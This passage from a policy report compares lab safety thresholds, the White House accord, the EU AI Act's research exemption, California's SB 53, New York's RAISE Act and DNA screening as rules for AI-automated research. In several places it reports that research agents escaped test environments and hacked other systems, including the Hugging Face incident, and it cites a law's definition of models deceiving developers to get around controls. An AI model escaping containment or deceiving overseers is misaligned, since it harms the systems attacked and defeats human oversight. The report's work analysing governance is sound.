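OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contain similar thresholds. The table uses the versions of April 2025 and September 2025.

| Company | Threshold for faster research | Threshold for full automation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the normal rate | Models could replace all its researchers | Planned safeguards and reports; a delay only in limited cases |
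| OpenAI | Every researcher has the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months | Stronger security at the lower level; a halt to development at the higher one until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security; a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

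OpenAI's upper threshold is much harder to reach than Anthropic's but has a much stricter consequence. The threshold is five times the 2024 rate of progress, at which a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks. A company that doubled its pace would fall well short of it. OpenAI's lower threshold seems close to the "research intern" it announced in September 2026. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

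All three companies decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold, and all three can rewrite it.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

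The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

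Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December auditing deadline by signing a contract. The standards are also internal, so an auditor might confirm that a company follows its own standard even if that standard is weak.

The December commitments do not specify what an auditor may see or publish. What an auditor could learn depends on the access a company grants, and Anthropic's arrangements show the range:

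| Type of check | What the outsider can see | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a risk report | Nearly all of the unredacted report, and answers to questions | Anything the company left out of the report and the answers |
| An assessment like METR's | Staff interviews, internal data and results from unreleased models | The company can remove non-public evidence from what the public reads |
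| Embedded evaluators | Day-to-day work, with access similar to an employee's | Work that the company keeps from ordinary employees |

Even an auditor with very good access could not verify a forecast about models that don't exist yet, or compare a company with competitors that refused access. For automated research, the most useful evidence would probably be the agents' logs and the alerts that staff dismissed, since OpenAI's staff had seen warnings weeks before the Hugging Face incident.

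Some auditors also want rules for themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful firms need protection from competitors who undercut them by doing less. Both writers work for firms that sell such audits, so they would benefit from rules that favour established auditors. But finance has had the same problem, because companies there also choose and pay their auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a regulator to inspect those auditors.

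### The EU AI Act and its research exemption

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and restrict models or withdraw them from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

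Powers under the EU AI Act are weakest before a model's release, which is when companies use it to automate research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses for research or prototyping before release.

This exemption may soon be tested. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers this kind of testing.

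The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Commission could argue that the agents were tested this way because they broke into real servers, but nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face. The Commission has a better argument when a company's research agents run on a model it already sells, because the provider's duty to manage systemic risk lasts for the model's whole life. The hardest case is a model that has never been on sale. The Act's preamble exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product, but the Commission could argue that the process of building the next product is essential to that product.

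### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more explicitly. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

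A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, but the summaries it gives the state about internal use stay confidential. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage through certain kinds of events. California can't order a company to stop its research or hand over a model for testing.

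Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. An incident like the Hugging Face attack would be hard to classify because the test was meant to provoke hacking but not an escape.

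New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law, and its rules on internal use are much the same. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. Federal opposition could still weaken both laws, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

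GovAI notes that the laws in California, New York and the EU built on company policies. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their own published plans. It doesn't make every promise in Anthropic's policy enforceable, because Anthropic covers its SB 53 obligations in a separate document.

The maximum fine is much larger under the EU Act than in California. A company with $50 billion in annual sales could be fined up to $1.5 billion under the EU Act, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. At the November rate, two years of AI use by the median OpenAI researcher would cost more than $1 million.

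### Orders for synthetic DNA

US rules on DNA screening depend mainly on who pays for the research. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with federal funding had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check their customers and compare orders with dangerous sequences. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. The framework never covered companies that use only private money, though many large suppliers voluntarily screen those companies' orders.

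Other laws apply regardless of funding. For example, a laboratory must register with the federal government to possess certain dangerous pathogens or genetic material that could produce some of the viruses among them. These laws control the most dangerous materials but don't require a supplier to notice a suspicious series of harmless-looking orders from an AI system.

### Two companies under these rules

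Suppose a large American AI company that signed the accord uses an unreleased model to develop that model's successor. Suppose also that a privately funded start-up in California rents another company's model to choose recipes for new battery materials, which robots then make.

| Rule | AI company | Materials start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety policy | Applies, but the company can change it | Only the model supplier's terms of use apply |
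| White House accord | Applies, voluntarily | Does not apply |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Disputed until release | Do not apply; the model's supplier has the duties |
| California's SB 53 | Applies to internal use | Does not apply |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | Does not apply |
| DNA screening | Does not apply to AI research | Does not apply unless it moves into biology |
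| Chemical and workplace safety law | Little relevance | Applies |

SB 53 is the only AI law in the table that clearly applies to the AI company today. It requires the company to assess the risks of its automated research and to tell the state about them. It does not limit how fast the research goes or set how much of it people must understand.

The start-up could come under more AI rules if it trained a model further, as Periodic Labs did with Neon. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Few start-ups would use that much on a leading model.

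Ordinary safety law matters much more to the start-up. US workplace rules require a laboratory to have a plan for protecting staff from hazardous chemicals. Federal chemicals law lets companies make small amounts of a new substance for research without the usual notice to regulators, but a "technically qualified individual" must use the substance or directly supervise its use. Regulators wrote that condition for people at a bench, and it is unclear whether a graduate student watching the robots by camera from home would satisfy it. Nothing in the table requires an independent test of whether the AI chooses safe experiments.

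### How much regulation?

AI companies increasingly support some regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of advanced AI. OpenAI wants companies to disclose their progress toward self-improving AI. Amodei still opposes a pause because he thinks that AI has great benefits, that companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not develop it first.

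Critics think the companies' actions contradict their warnings. On November 18, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

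The two sides disagree about what one company's restraint would achieve. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. That could well be true, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them slows down. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to automate its own research and a warning that it will lose to its competitors if it fails to do so. Amodei's speed limits would test his position better than voluntary audits, because they would restrict Anthropic too.

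International rules could reduce the fear of losing to a less careful competitor. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. Compliance would be hard to verify because commercial work and automated research use the same chips, so inspectors would need access to companies' records as well as their data centres.

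Opponents worry that stricter rules would slow useful science or strengthen the largest companies. Fixed costs are a real problem for small firms. A $2 million safety report would be trivial for Google but would take almost 3% of Edison Scientific's $70 million seed round. California and New York largely avoid this problem by exempting smaller developers, and Anthropic also recommends exempting them. A limit on self-improvement would still let a materials laboratory run its experiments, but the laboratory would have to wait longer for better general models.
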